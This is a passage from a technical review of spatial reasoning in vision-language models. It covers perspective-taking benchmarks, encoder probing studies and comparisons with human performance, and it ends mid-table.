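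The test of chain of thought covered only three models, all small and specialised. On questions about the view from behind, using only the picture, Cosmos-Reason1-7B gained most, with its kappa rising from −0.35 to 0.30, while SpaceThinker-3B fell from −0.25 to −0.55. For the view from the side, also using only the picture, none of the three had a kappa above 0.14 with or without written reasoning. This fits the geometry, since writing out the steps gives a model room to apply a word-swapping rule, which works only for the view from behind. Three small models are too few to confirm this explanation.

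SpinBench subtasks that took people longer also tended to have lower model accuracy, with a correlation of −0.54. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benchmark measures a difficulty that people and models share. The correlation accounts for about 29% of the variation between subtasks. It does not show that people and models solve the questions in the same way, because clutter and partly hidden objects would slow people down and mislead models whatever method each used.

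### Copying the camera's view

In two SpinBench tasks, a model sees two pictures of a person who has turned their head and must say which way they turned. One task asks for the direction from the viewer's perspective, the other from the person's. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.94 from the viewer's perspective and −0.66 from the person's, or about 97% and 17% correct with two options. Because 17% is far below chance, the model evidently saw the turn but usually described it from the viewer's perspective even when asked for the person's. Molmo-7B, a much smaller open model, had the same two scores. GPT-5 did not show this pattern, with a kappa of 0.63 from the viewer's perspective and 0.55 from the person's.

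FlipSet, the toy-monkey test in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, measures the copying directly, because one of its four options is always the string as the camera sees it. If the camera sees "81", the right answer is "18", and the other two options are "78", which resembles the right answer, and "87". The test has 28 strings, each with 12 arrangements of the options. The 103 models averaged 8.96%, half of them scored 5.36% or less, and the best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 33.9%.

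Models gave the camera's view in 75.88% of all answers. The study's abstract gives this figure as the share of errors, but its breakdown of results includes correct answers in the total. The camera's view made up about 83% of errors. Among model families with several members, the rate of camera's-view answers varied widely. Five InternLM models gave the camera's view 97.3% of the time, and three Qwen models did so 53.9% of the time.

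To find out why, the researchers gave 24 of the models two simpler tasks with the same pictures. In one, the models only had to recognise that the monkey sees something different from the camera, and they averaged 90.4%. In the other, they had to rotate the string 180° with no monkey involved, and they averaged 26.1%. On the full task, the same models averaged 10.3%. The researchers conclude that models have both abilities but cannot combine them.

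For most of the models, the data do not support that conclusion, because 26.1% on a four-option test is close to guessing. A model that cannot turn a string has no second ability to combine with recognising that the monkey sees something different. The argument fits a few large models better. Qwen2.5-VL-72B always recognised the difference and turned 50.5% of the strings correctly. If it had combined the two abilities without loss, it should have scored about 50% on the full task, but it scored 33.9%. InternVL2.5-38B scored 100% and 51.4% on the simpler tasks and 31.0% on the full one. Turning also seems to be the main obstacle, since scores on the full task correlated with scores on turning (0.75) but not with scores on recognising the difference (0.01).

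The lower score on the full task may partly reflect how models guess when they cannot find the answer. When asked for a turned string, they spread their guesses, because an unchanged string is plainly wrong. But the string in the picture looks like a reasonable answer to what the monkey sees, so they choose it. That would lower scores from chance to well below it without any loss of ability.

### Quarter turns

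The view from directly opposite is usually the hardest for people, but it seems to be one of the easier cases for models that reason before answering. In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed four OpenAI models a room from above, with a person standing in it and a character such as 6 or 9 on the floor. The person could face any direction, with 0° matching the viewer's perspective and 180° the opposite. The models had trouble telling which way the person was looking, so Prunty and colleagues added an arrow to show it.

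One level 1 question asked whether the person could see the character. o4-mini was right 99% of the time when the two perspectives were within 45° of each other and 98% when they were nearly opposite, but only 81% to 83% in between. A level 2 question asked which character the person saw, and o4-mini scored 45% for similar perspectives, about 30% at intermediate angles and 57% for nearly opposite ones. Plotted over the full circle, scores for o3 and o4-mini form an M shape and are high only near 0° and 180°. Prunty and colleagues think these models use a mirroring shortcut, which swaps left and right or turns a 6 into a 9 but fails at the angles in between.

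GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which do not reason before answering, had a different pattern. When asked whether the character was on the person's left or right, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% when the person and the camera had similar perspectives to 19% when their perspectives were nearly opposite. Because there were only two options, 19% means that GPT-4o usually answered from the camera's viewpoint.

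In the hardest questions, two characters lay on the floor and the models had to say which one the person saw on a given side, which meant turning the characters and the layout together. As the person's view diverged from the model's, o3's accuracy fell from 77% to about 30% and GPT-4o's fell from 75% to 2%. The mirroring shortcut therefore failed even for opposite views when the models had to make two changes at once.

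A second experiment used the Director Task, a standard psychology test. The model faces a shelf with 16 compartments, and a director on the other side asks for an object, such as the rightmost blue one. Some compartments have solid backs, so the director cannot see the objects in them and cannot be asking for one of those. o3 chose correctly 97% of the time when no hidden object fitted the description and 37% when one did. Reversing left and right lowered o3's accuracy much less, from 85% to 77%, but lowered o4-mini's from 76% to 11%. A version of the shelf drawn in text characters gave the same pattern, so misreading the image is not the whole problem. All four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

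*CVT-Bench* (Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of the shortcut in newer models. Five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, saw one picture of a scene and answered questions about how the same objects would look from nine directions, 45° apart, and from directly above. Accuracy was highest from the original viewpoint, lowest near 90° and 270°, and partly recovered at 180°. When a model got a quarter turn wrong, 74% to 82% of its wrong answers matched the relation that holds from the front or from behind. Other equally wrong answers made up 4% to 8%. Every model showed this preference, whether the input was a picture, a list of object positions or a list of relations.

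### Keeping several views consistent

Testing one viewpoint at a time can miss contradictions between a model's answers. Suppose a model says that a cup is left of a bowl when seen from the front and also when seen from behind. The first answer requires the cup's *x*-coordinate to be smaller than the bowl's, and the second requires it to be larger, so no layout fits both. Vellamcheti and colleagues turned all of a model's answers about a scene into inequalities like these and checked whether any layout could satisfy them all.

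Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers fitted a possible layout in 97% of the computer-generated scenes, GPT-5.2's in 63%, and those of Kimi K2.5 and two Qwen 3.5 models in fewer than 10%. The last three models still had F1 scores between 71% and 73%. F1 combines the share of a model's stated relations that were correct with the share of the correct relations that it stated. A model can therefore answer most questions about a room correctly even when no possible room fits all its answers.

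When Vellamcheti and colleagues put 20 scenes into one prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of possible layouts fell from 97% to 1%, and its F1 score fell from 94.2% to 68.2%. Length alone does not explain the drop, because in a smaller matched comparison, replacing the other 19 scenes with irrelevant text of the same length raised the score from 69.5% to 88.3%. Three people who answered about 180 questions on each type of scene had F1 scores of 84.9% on generated scenes and 81.8% on real rooms, compared with model averages of 79.9% and 70.7%. The human scores are rough because they cover only three scenes of each type, but they suggest that the gap between people and the best models is small for one scene at a time.

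The models do much worse when they have to build the scene from several pictures. *MindCube* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) contains 21,154 questions about real places, each shown in a few photographs taken from different viewpoints. In the Rotation setting, the camera stays in one spot and turns. In the Around setting, it moves around a group of objects, so a left-right relation in one photograph becomes a front-back relation in another. In the Among setting, each photograph shows the same central object with a different neighbour behind it, and the model has to work out the layout of all the neighbours.

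| | Rotation | Around | Among |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.3% | 41.6% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 38.4% | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.4% | 47.6% | 44.2% |
| Chance level | 36.4% | 30.7% | 32.3% |

On MindCube, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly solved the questions where the camera only turned (the Rotation setting), but not those where it moved to a new position. The overall score doesn't show this difference because 86% of the questions are in the Among setting, where the camera moves. GPT-5 scored 47.59% overall, almost the same as DeepSeek-VL2-Small's 47.62%, though DeepSeek-VL2-Small scored 37% on Rotation. Epoch AI puts human accuracy at about 95% on a subset of the questions.

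Wang and colleagues tried to improve Qwen2.5-VL-3B's performance without further training. Adding photographs taken between the existing viewpoints made no difference. Giving the model a correct map of the scene from above, with the positions and directions of objects and cameras, lowered its score from 37.8% to 32.0%. When the model also wrote out its reasoning, it scored 41.4%. Since the map already gave the layout, this small model had trouble using a layout as well as working one out.

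Photographs taken from a few positions always miss parts of a scene. In *Beyond Localization*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2026) avoided most of this problem by using 360° pictures that capture nearly the whole room. They told 14 models to imagine standing at the cabinet, facing the table, and turning 90° clockwise, and then asked what was in front of them. The models averaged 7.13%, against 6.67% for chance. The test does not isolate the change of viewpoint, because models may read stretched panoramic pictures badly. They also averaged only 13.49%, against 12.5% for chance, when asked for the direction from one object to another without any change of viewpoint.

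In *Same Space or Not*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a harder test of whether they can fit views together. Each of the 1,000 questions shows a computer-generated room from four positions, but one of the views shows the room after a change. The model has to find the view that contradicts the others. In one question, a basketball is visible in two views and missing from the other two. One of these shows the empty spot where the ball should be, so that view is the answer. The other doesn't include that part of the room, so it contradicts nothing.

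People got 83.3% right. GPT-6 Astra Pro got 39.7%, and the other five models got between 14.3% and 24.2%, below the 25% expected by chance. The type of change made a large difference.

| Change to the room | GPT-6 Astra Pro | People |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| An object replaced or recoloured | 83.2% | 97.0% |
| Room mirrored | 64.4% | 95.1% |
| An object removed | 61.4% | 98.0% |
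| An object moved | 27.2% | 71.6% |
| An object rotated | 7.2% | 76.0% |

GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 7.2% on rotated objects, far below chance, so it favored wrong views. Cao and colleagues deliberately included unchanged views that look odd because something is hidden or appears from an unusual side. In an early round of the study, models chose these views much more often than the other unchanged ones. When Cao and colleagues replaced them with a clear frontal view, GPT-6 Astra Pro's score on moved objects rose from below 30% to above 60%. Most of the difficulty is therefore in telling a changed room from a changed viewpoint, not in noticing differences. Comparing whole pictures did not work either. When 17 vision encoders picked the picture least like the others, they scored between 16.9% and 21.7%.

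The models also had to explain their choices, and people checked whether the pictures supported each explanation. Of the six models' 1,368 correct choices, 29.5% had no valid support. When only supported answers count, GPT-6 Astra Pro's score falls from 39.7% to 34.9%.

### Why do models answer from the camera's side?

Training captions are one possible cause. People usually describe a photograph as they see it, so "left" and "right" in captions would mostly be from the camera's viewpoint. Zhang and colleagues think this is the likely source of the bias in SpinBench. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, found that LAION-2B, a large set of captioned web images, contains little reliable material for learning spatial relations. Lee and colleagues provide evidence that training text shapes a model's defaults. They tested nine models with questions in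 109 languages and found that English conventions tended to dominate, even in languages whose speakers use "in front" differently.

This evidence is indirect. A proper test would compare models trained on captions written from different viewpoints. Captions could also explain only a model's default answer, not why it keeps that answer when a question names another viewpoint. Kamath and colleagues found that neither giving more weight to captions with prepositions nor fine-tuning on their own spatial examples was enough to solve the problem. More recent attempts include the special tokens proposed in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models* (2026).

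Ambiguous questions explain some of the errors. In SpinBench's head-turning task, people had a kappa of 0.61 when left and right were the turning person's own, and 0.25 when they were the viewer's. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.94 in the viewer's case. People seem to assume that a turn to the left means the turning person's left, even when told to use the viewer's. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose a picture of a face seen from the left or right, it did better with the person's own sides (a kappa of 0.37) than with the viewer's (−0.72). It may have learned a usual meaning for each phrase, such as "left profile" for the left side of someone's face, and applied it regardless of the viewpoint specified.

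FlipSet is also ambiguous. The researchers describe the card as standing upright with the monkey facing its back, but the answer key rotates the string by 180° in its own plane, as if the card lay flat between the monkey and the camera. From behind an upright card, the monkey would see a blank sheet or, if the card were transparent, a mirror image. When the card showed "q", DeepSeek-VL-7B answered "p", the mirror image, and was marked wrong because the correct answer in the key was "b". Some of the errors may therefore come from a reasonable reading of the scene. For most of the strings, though, the camera's view is wrong on either reading, so the finding that models often copy it still holds.

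Ambiguity can't account for the rest. SpinBench defines the frame of reference in every question, and Prunty and colleagues' director says "from my point of view". Lee and colleagues named the frame in some prompts, for example by asking about the woman's viewpoint, and found that models adapted poorly. *Same Space or Not* doesn't depend on the meaning of "left", yet it has some of the largest gaps between models and people.

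Most of the results fit the idea that models do not carry out the change of viewpoint. In SpinBench, they failed at side views even when the prompt stated the relation. In CVT-Bench, most wrong answers for quarter turns would have been right for the front or back view. o3 and o4-mini did well at 0° and 180° and badly in between. A model that swaps direction words, or leaves them as they are, would produce all three patterns without representing the scene from a new position.

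In *Same Space or Not*, Cao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra Pro the exact position and direction of each camera for 100 of the questions, along with advice on how to compare views. It got 61% right, compared with 40% with the advice alone. On moved objects, its score rose from 20% to 70%, and all of its correct choices had valid support. The model could use the camera positions to work out where an object should appear, so much of the difficulty was in inferring the camera positions and directions from the pictures. On rotated objects, its score rose only from 17% to 39%, so judging which way an object faced remained hard.

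Models do sometimes seem to make the transformation. GPT-5's kappa of 0.53 on side views with the relation stated is well above chance, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers described a possible layout for nearly every generated scene when it saw one scene at a time. Training can also help. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 700 of their questions, with explanations of what had changed, and its score rose from 21.9% to 41.8% on new rooms and from 23.9% to 58.2% on rotated objects. They left the vision encoder unchanged, so its features must already have carried some usable information about which way the objects faced. What the model learned was fragile, since it got only 11.9% of the questions right in all four orders of the pictures.

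## Where in the model is spatial information lost?

A VLM could fail at spatial reasoning in three places. First, the vision encoder may not capture the geometry. Nothing that reads the encoder's output could then recover it, so training only the language model would not help. Second, the features may contain the geometry, but the language model may not use it when answering. A separate model reading the same features should then succeed where the VLM fails, and a different prompt or more training should help. Cao and colleagues improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B without changing its vision encoder, which suggests that the rest of the model had been making little use of the encoder's features. Third, the language model may receive all the information it needs but be unable to carry out the rotation or change of viewpoint. It should then fail even when the prompt states the facts in words, as GPT-4o did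 on SpinBench's side views.

Different explanations can hold for different tasks in the same model, so a result about counting does not settle the question for rotation.

### What a probe can show

A probe is a small model trained to predict one property, such as the number of blocks in an object, from another model's features. Researchers run images through the frozen encoder, train the probe on the resulting features and test it on new images. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the features for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

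If a probe does well on new images, the features contain enough information to work out the property. But the model may not use that information, and the property may not be explicitly represented, because a more powerful probe can do part of the calculation itself. For example, a list of a room's corner points contains enough information to work out the floor area, but the area still has to be calculated. Researchers often retrain the probe on shuffled labels as a check, since a probe that also does well on those is picking up something other than the property.

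A failed probe is harder to interpret, because many probes first average the features of all the patches, which can erase the spatial information being tested. Suppose each patch had only four features: red, blue, left and right. An image with a red patch on the left and a blue patch on the right would then have the same average as an image with the two colors swapped.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Average |
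|---|---|---|---|
| Red cup on the left, blue cup on the right | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
| Red cup on the right, blue cup on the left | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |

The patch features show where each cup is, but their averages are identical for the two pictures, so no probe on the averages could tell the pictures apart. Real features are richer than in this example, and the encoder mixes information between patches, so probes on averaged features often work to some extent. When they fail, the information may still be in the individual patch features.

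### Vision encoders on their own

In September 2025, Mason and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark probed four families of vision encoder. Google's ViT was trained to assign images to labelled categories, and CLIP was trained to match images with captions. Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained without labels or captions, by having one network learn to reproduce another's output for differently cropped and altered copies of the same image.

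Each of the seven datasets had 20,000 pairs of images. The second image showed the same thing rotated in half of the pairs and a mirrored version in the other half. Some datasets used cube figures like those of Shepard and Metzler, others used words or strings of letters, and others used computer-generated photographs of fruit on a table. Mason and colleagues trained a separate probe for every layer of every encoder. Each probe averaged the patch features of each image, passed both averages through the same small network and classified the pair from the differences between the two outputs.

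CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 did better than the supervised ViT. Every family scored above chance at some layer when both views of a cube figure came from the same height, but when the height could also change, only the largest DINOv3 model did, and only around layer 18. Scores tended to level off in the middle layers and fall towards the end. Many VLMs take their features from the last or nearly last layer, so they may receive less information about an object's orientation than the middle layers contain.

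Mason and colleagues fed the larger DINO encoders pictures of one cube figure rotated in steps through a full circle, then plotted the features in two dimensions. The points formed a smooth ring in order of angle at layer 16 but not at layer 3. Some encoders therefore represent an object's orientation as a continuous quantity without being trained to.

Mason and colleagues suggest that learning categories teaches an encoder to ignore orientation, since a chair seen from any side is still a chair. This plausibly explains ViT's poor results, but it explains the other results less easily. The altered copies in DINO training include left-right flips, which should teach an encoder to ignore mirroring, yet DINOv3 detected mirroring best. MAE, a Meta encoder that learns without labels by filling in missing parts of images, failed at every layer. DINOv3 also trained on about 1.7 billion images, far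 more than ViT, so the study can't separate the effect of the training objective from that of the data.

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, compared the accuracy of probes at several points inside VLMs with that of the models' own answers. For recognising and counting objects, probes on the encoder's features usually scored above 90%, well above the models' answers. For judging whether one object was above, below, left or right of another, the probes scored only about 50% in LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM built on CLIP, with chance at 25%. The 13B version of the model answered 74.0% of these questions correctly.

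The spatial information that the language model uses must have passed through the encoder, its only source of information about the picture. The language model could not have been guessing from the wording, because the one behind LLaVA-1.5 scored 25.6% without the picture. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses spatial information and that the language model makes up for some of the loss, but the probes, which used averaged features, missed information that the encoder had passed on.

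### Counting the blocks of each colour

BedBench, a benchmark from October 2026, uses the same objects for questions, probes and altered pictures. A program builds each object from 10 to 15 connected cubes in 4 to 12 colours and draws it from two opposite sides. The 13 tasks include counting the cubes, checking whether the object fits inside a box, and finding the flat projection that does not belong to it. In the hardest comparison between people and models, the answer must list the exact number of cubes of each colour, and one wrong number makes the whole answer wrong.

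The researchers tested 12 open models and four closed ones: GPT-5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most tasks had 100 questions. In the table, "best constant answer" is the score for always giving the most common correct answer.

| Task | People (95% interval) | Best model | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of each colour | 93.3% (79–98) | 7.2% | 1.0% |
| Number of colours | 83.3% (66–93) | 70.0% | 24.0% |
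| Most common colours | 76.7% (59–88) | 37.0% | 9.0% |
| Total blocks | 76.7% (59–88) | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| Flat projection that doesn't belong | 76.7% (59–88) | 55.7% | 37.3% |
| Fits in the box | 73.3% (56–86) | 91.6% | 50.0% |
| Has a column above a given height | 63.3% (46–78) | 90.0% | 77.0% |
| Differences between two objects | 23.3% (12–41) | 2.0% | 5.0% |

The human scores are rough because they come from 30 unpaid volunteers aged 16 to 35, recruited through the researchers' own networks, who each answered one question per task. A single answer moves a score by 3.3 points. On the column task, people scored lower than they would have by always answering no, so some of them may have misunderstood the question or rushed it. These problems don't change the result on colour counts, where even the bottom of the human interval is more than ten times the best model's score. The models' lead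 on the column task is much less secure.

The all-or-nothing scoring explains only part of the models' low scores. With their default short answers, the 12 open models were off by an average of 0.80 blocks per colour, worse than the 0.69 they would have got by always answering with the average count for each colour. Accepting any list in which every count was within one block of the truth would have raised the average score from about 1% to 20.9%. For colours that were present, the models counted too many blocks 52.7% of the time and too few 14.8% of the time. They may have counted blocks twice when both views showed them, though the researchers did not test this directly.

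Asking about one colour at a time made no difference on average. The models correctly counted 33.2% of the colours present this way, and 32.5% when they listed all the colours at once.

Turning the objects into flat pictures helped much more. The researchers drew the same blocks as separate square tiles, so that none was hidden and each appeared once. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, went from 3.0% to 52.4%, and most of its remaining errors came from calling gold tiles yellow. When the researchers treated gold and yellow as one colour, it scored 89.8% on the tiles and 6.0% on the 3D objects, so it can evidently count coloured squares. The 3D pictures add hidden surfaces, a second view to combine with the first and a less regular layout. The test changes all three together, so it doesn't show which causes the lower scores.

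#### The counts are recoverable from the features

The researchers then trained probes on the features of the frozen Qwen3.5-27B. Some probes averaged the patch features, some learned which patches to give weight to (attention probes), and others estimated each patch's contribution to every colour and summed the contributions (patch-sum probes). All scores are for the same 100 objects.

| What produced the counts | Exactly right |
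|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B itself | 3.0% |
| Probe on averaged features, about 80 training objects | 1.5% |
| Probe on averaged features, 900 training objects | 21.0% |
| Attention probe on the encoder's output, 800 training objects | 61.7% |
| Attention probe on the language model's input, 800 training objects | 65.0% |
| Patch-sum probe on the encoder's output, 800 training objects | 77.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B after fine-tuning its language model on 800 objects | 68.6% |

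The better probes show that the encoder does not lose the counts in this task, although the averaged probe with 80 objects alone would have suggested that it does. They also show that the projection layer, which cuts the number of patches per view from 676 to 169, does not destroy the information. The attention probe's score was still rising when the training objects ran out, so 65.0% is a lower bound on what the features allow. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, had a similar gap, as the attention probe scored 44.7% and the model scored 4.0%.

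The patch-sum probe adds up contributions from both views, so it has to learn not to count the same block twice. The language model may be unable to do this without training. The probes therefore do not show that the language model receives finished counts and fails to report them. Two of the three explanations remain open: the language model may not use the information, or it may be unable to calculate the counts from it.

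Fine-tuning the language model with the encoder and projection layer frozen raised its score from 3.0% to 68.6%. This means it can learn to make better use of the same features. The 800 training objects came from the same generator as the test objects, so it isn't clear whether the skill would carry over to other shapes.

#### Answers that contradict each other

The counts also determine which colours are most common, so the researchers asked the fine-tuned model that question about the same objects. It answered correctly 35.0% of the time from the pictures and 74.2% of the time when given its own counts as text instead. For objects it had counted exactly right, it scored 40.8% from the pictures and 99.4% from the text.

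The model therefore learned to list the counts when a prompt asked for them, but it didn't use them for a closely related question. It also answered without written reasoning, so it couldn't write out the counts before finding the most common colours. The text result suggests that it would have contradicted itself much less if it had written them out first.

Fine-tuning did not cause the contradictions. Across the 12 open models, the colours a model named as most common matched its own counts for 21.6% of objects, compared with 2.4% expected by chance. The total number of blocks a model reported agreed with the sum of its colour counts no more often than chance. Most of the models that Vellamcheti and colleagues tested also contradicted themselves about viewpoints, giving answers that no possible room could satisfy.

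#### Larger models and longer reasoning

In the Qwen3.5 family, going from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters raised accuracy on six tasks by 18 to 42 points. The score for number of colours rose from 6.0% to 45.2%, but the score for exact colour counts rose only from 0% to 3.0%. Probes for simple quantities did about equally well on the encoders of the smallest and largest models, so most of the gain seems to come from the larger language models making better use of much the same visual information.

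Written reasoning helped with questions that a model can break down into a list. When the open models could reason for up to 1,024 tokens, their accuracy on the number of colours rose from 27.1% to 41.0% on average. Accuracy on total blocks fell from 29.2% to 20.2%, and accuracy on exact colour counts barely changed, from 0.7% to 1.0%. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens for the two largest models did not restore accuracy on total blocks. The open models often ran out of tokens before finishing, but the four closed models, at high reasoning settings, also scored only 1% to 6% on colour counts.

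The researchers also read 65 samples of written reasoning, and 42 of the 44 that ended in a wrong answer contained a misreading of the picture. As in the error studies of rotation, this is weak evidence about the encoder, because its features may have contained enough information for a correct description.

### When the information reaches the answer

Probing a model's features doesn't show whether the model uses the information found there, but changing the features and checking how its answers change can. Wang and Xu (2026) did this in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* with ten open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, asking which quarter of a picture an object was in, such as the top left.

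For each layer of a model, Wang and Xu collected the features at the word that names the object and averaged them for each quarter of the image. They subtracted the bottom-right average from the top-left average to get a direction representing the difference between the two positions. They then added five times this difference to the features partway through the model, checked whether the answer changed to "top left", and subtracted the effect of adding a random vector of the same size.

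Pushing along the position directions in the early layers had almost no effect in any of the ten models, but in the middle layers it changed answers in all of them. The largest effect was in DeepSeek's Janus-Pro-7B, where the push moved 32.5% more answers to the target than a random push did. Earlier research found these directions in early layers, so a model can represent where something is long before that information starts to affect the answer.

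The effect of the push also depended on the prompt. The push worked in all ten models when they had to answer with only a letter. When the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", the effect nearly vanished in eight of them. It returned in every model when the prompt asked for a description of where the object was. In InternVL3-8B, the effects for these three prompts were 23.6, 0 and 16.4 points.

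Wang and Xu interpret this as chain of thought blocking the route from the object's word to the answer, which might help to explain why written reasoning lowered the scores of most open models on SpatialViz-Bench. The measurement probably overstates the block, because it compares the scores of the letters A to D straight after the prompt, before a model that is about to reason would write an answer letter. When Wang and Xu repeated the measurement in three models at the point where the answer letter appeared, the push still raised the target letter's score. In three models that could do the task with chain of thought, pushing towards a wrong quarter still cut accuracy by 13 to 16 points. At least some of the information was therefore reaching the answer by a later route.

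A search for the component responsible in InternVL3-8B found that switching off one of the 32 attention heads in layer 27 restored part of the effect under chain of thought. Attention heads control which earlier words and patches the model draws on. The same search in LLaVA-OneVision-7B found no comparable head.

The study supports the idea that spatial information can be present in a model without showing up in its answer. But which quarter of a picture an object lies in is visible, and the position codes of the object's patches nearly determine it. The experiment involves no rotation or second viewpoint, so it can't show whether a model could use such information to work out a view it hasn't seen.

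### Proposed causes

#### Training objectives

The way CLIP-style encoders are trained could explain why their features lack some spatial detail. Training moves each image's embedding towards the embedding of its caption. If captions that differ only in a spatial word have nearly the same embedding, training does little to make the image encoder distinguish the scenes they describe.

Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, tested the caption half of this argument. They wrote captions from labelled scenes and trained a probe on them to predict the relation. To test the probe, they changed one relation in the captions, for example by replacing "on" with "beneath", and checked whether it predicted the new relation. For comparison, they trained another probe on word counts alone.

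| Points above chance | Probe on CLIP's caption summary | Probe on word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Changed colour | 31.2 | 33.2 |
| Changed spatial relation | 7.0 | 37.2 |

CLIP's summary of a caption kept almost all of the information about colour but less than a fifth of the information about spatial relations. A probe at the relation word scored 93.0 points above chance out of a possible 93.8, so the loss happened when the encoder condensed the caption. Long captions account for part of the loss. When Garg and Shani cut each caption down to the one changed sentence, the summary kept about half of the relation information available from word counts.

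They did not probe image encoders, and VLMs such as LLaVA use CLIP's image encoder without its text encoder. The claim that image features are also poor is therefore an inference from the poor caption summaries. The scarcity of spatial captions in LAION-2B is consistent with that inference. Chandhok and colleagues estimate that about 0.2% of its captions are spatial, compared with about 35% of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5.

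BedBench tests the effect of the training objective more directly by comparing DINOv2 with Depth Anything V2, a version of DINOv2 with extra training to estimate how far away things are. The correlation between the true number of blocks and the number estimated by probes rose from 0.53 with DINOv2's features to 0.65 with Depth Anything V2's. Accuracy on exact colour counts stayed at 0%, but those probes used averaged features and few training objects, and the same method also failed on features that did contain the counts.

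#### Position codes

Some VLMs pass image patches to the language model as a single sequence, row by row. In a grid 32 patches wide, a patch is one place away from its neighbour to the right but 32 places away from the patch below it. The last patch of one row and the first patch of the next are adjacent in the sequence but lie at opposite edges of the image. Position codes that record the row and column separately avoid these distortions. In experiments with variants of LLaVA, using such codes and image encoders trained with other objectives improved spatial reasoning but did not fix it.

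Position codes can't be the whole problem. The mirroring experiment showed that they affect the answers of Qwen and InternVL models, and even perfect codes would lack the depth information needed to work out a view from the side.

#### Feature norms and attention

In some VLMs, image features have much larger norms than word features, and some researchers argue that this drowns out position information. The norm of a patch's feature list is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Adding a position code of norm 1, at right angles, to a feature list of norm 100 changes the list's direction by about 0.6°, while adding the same code to a list of norm 1 changes it by 45°. The argument applies to models that add position codes to the features. The encoders of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 instead rotate parts of the features by an angle that depends on position, and a larger norm does not shrink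 that angle.

Attention sets how much weight a model gives each patch, and other researchers have traced spatial errors to attention on irrelevant parts of the picture. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, looked for the patches that drive a model's output. They damaged an image with noise or blur, restored the original features of one patch at one layer and measured how much of the original output came back. In CLIP, the correlation between a patch's effect and its overlap with the object in question was 0.062 over 100 images. In six larger VLMs, it was between −0.02 and 0.09.

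The result is preliminary, and the way Kumar S and colleagues measure overlap makes it hard to interpret. They divide the area shared by the patch and the object's box by the total area the two cover, so a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. One of their examples of an influential patch in the wrong place scores 0.049, so it could lie entirely inside the box. Patches outside the object can also carry information about it, because the encoder mixes features between patches.

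### Do the answers depend on the picture?

Visual grounding means that an answer depends on what the image shows. The simplest test is to remove the image, which BedBench did with three open models. Gemma 4 31B's scores show that this dependence is uneven.

| Task | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| Number of colours | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| Total blocks | 35.0% | 0.0% |
| Has a column above a given height | 83.0% | 23.0% |
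| Visible floors | 61.0% | 43.0% |
| Flat projection that doesn't belong | 47.3% | 37.3% |
| Whether the outline is symmetrical | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| Total blocks, five options | 78.0% | 100.0% |

Without images, the models mostly gave one fixed answer per task. All three answered "3" to every question about visible floors, which was right 43% of the time. Gemma 4 31B's score of 56.0% on symmetry with images is therefore no evidence that it can judge symmetry.

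The last row of the table shows results for a deliberately flawed version of the total-blocks question. The researchers made it multiple choice, listed the five options in order of size and always made the middle one correct. The open models scored 39.0 points higher on average than on the version without options, and Gemma 4 31B got a perfect score by choosing the third option without seeing the picture. Benchmarks that shuffle their options avoid this flaw, but the result shows how much a score can rise without the model getting any more information from the picture.

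The drop to zero on the colour questions shows that the models use images. Their failures on harder questions therefore don't come from ignoring the image, and a test that removes the image can't detect them. For example, the camera's-view answers on FlipSet are wrong but depend entirely on the picture. Consistency is a stricter test, because a model that had worked out an object's structure would not give colour counts that disagree with its total.

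For colour counts, the evidence indicates that the failure is in the language model rather than the encoder. The evidence is less clear for rotation and viewpoint. The Danish study found that most encoders fail on the hardest rotations, but its probes used averaged features, which missed information in both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3.5-27B. On SpinBench's side views, many language models fail even when the prompt supplies the facts. None of the probes in these studies tested whether a VLM's language model receives enough information to work out an unseen side view, so it is still unknown how much of that failure begins in the encoder.

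## Have newer models closed the gap with people?

Whether the gap has closed depends on the test, even for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beats people on one set of simple questions and comes fairly close to them at drawing floor plans, but it does little more than half as well as people at working out what a picture implies.

Four tests from 2026 allow a direct comparison between models and people. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* measures how well models draw the floor plan of an apartment from photographs. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests 25 models on things that a picture or short video implies but does not show. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) asks models the same simple questions several times to see whether they always answer correctly. *Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) has models count stacked objects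 and compare two views of a stack.

| Test | Date of scores | Best model | Its score | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint-Bench 2 | Late 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.586 | 0.497 | 0.586 |
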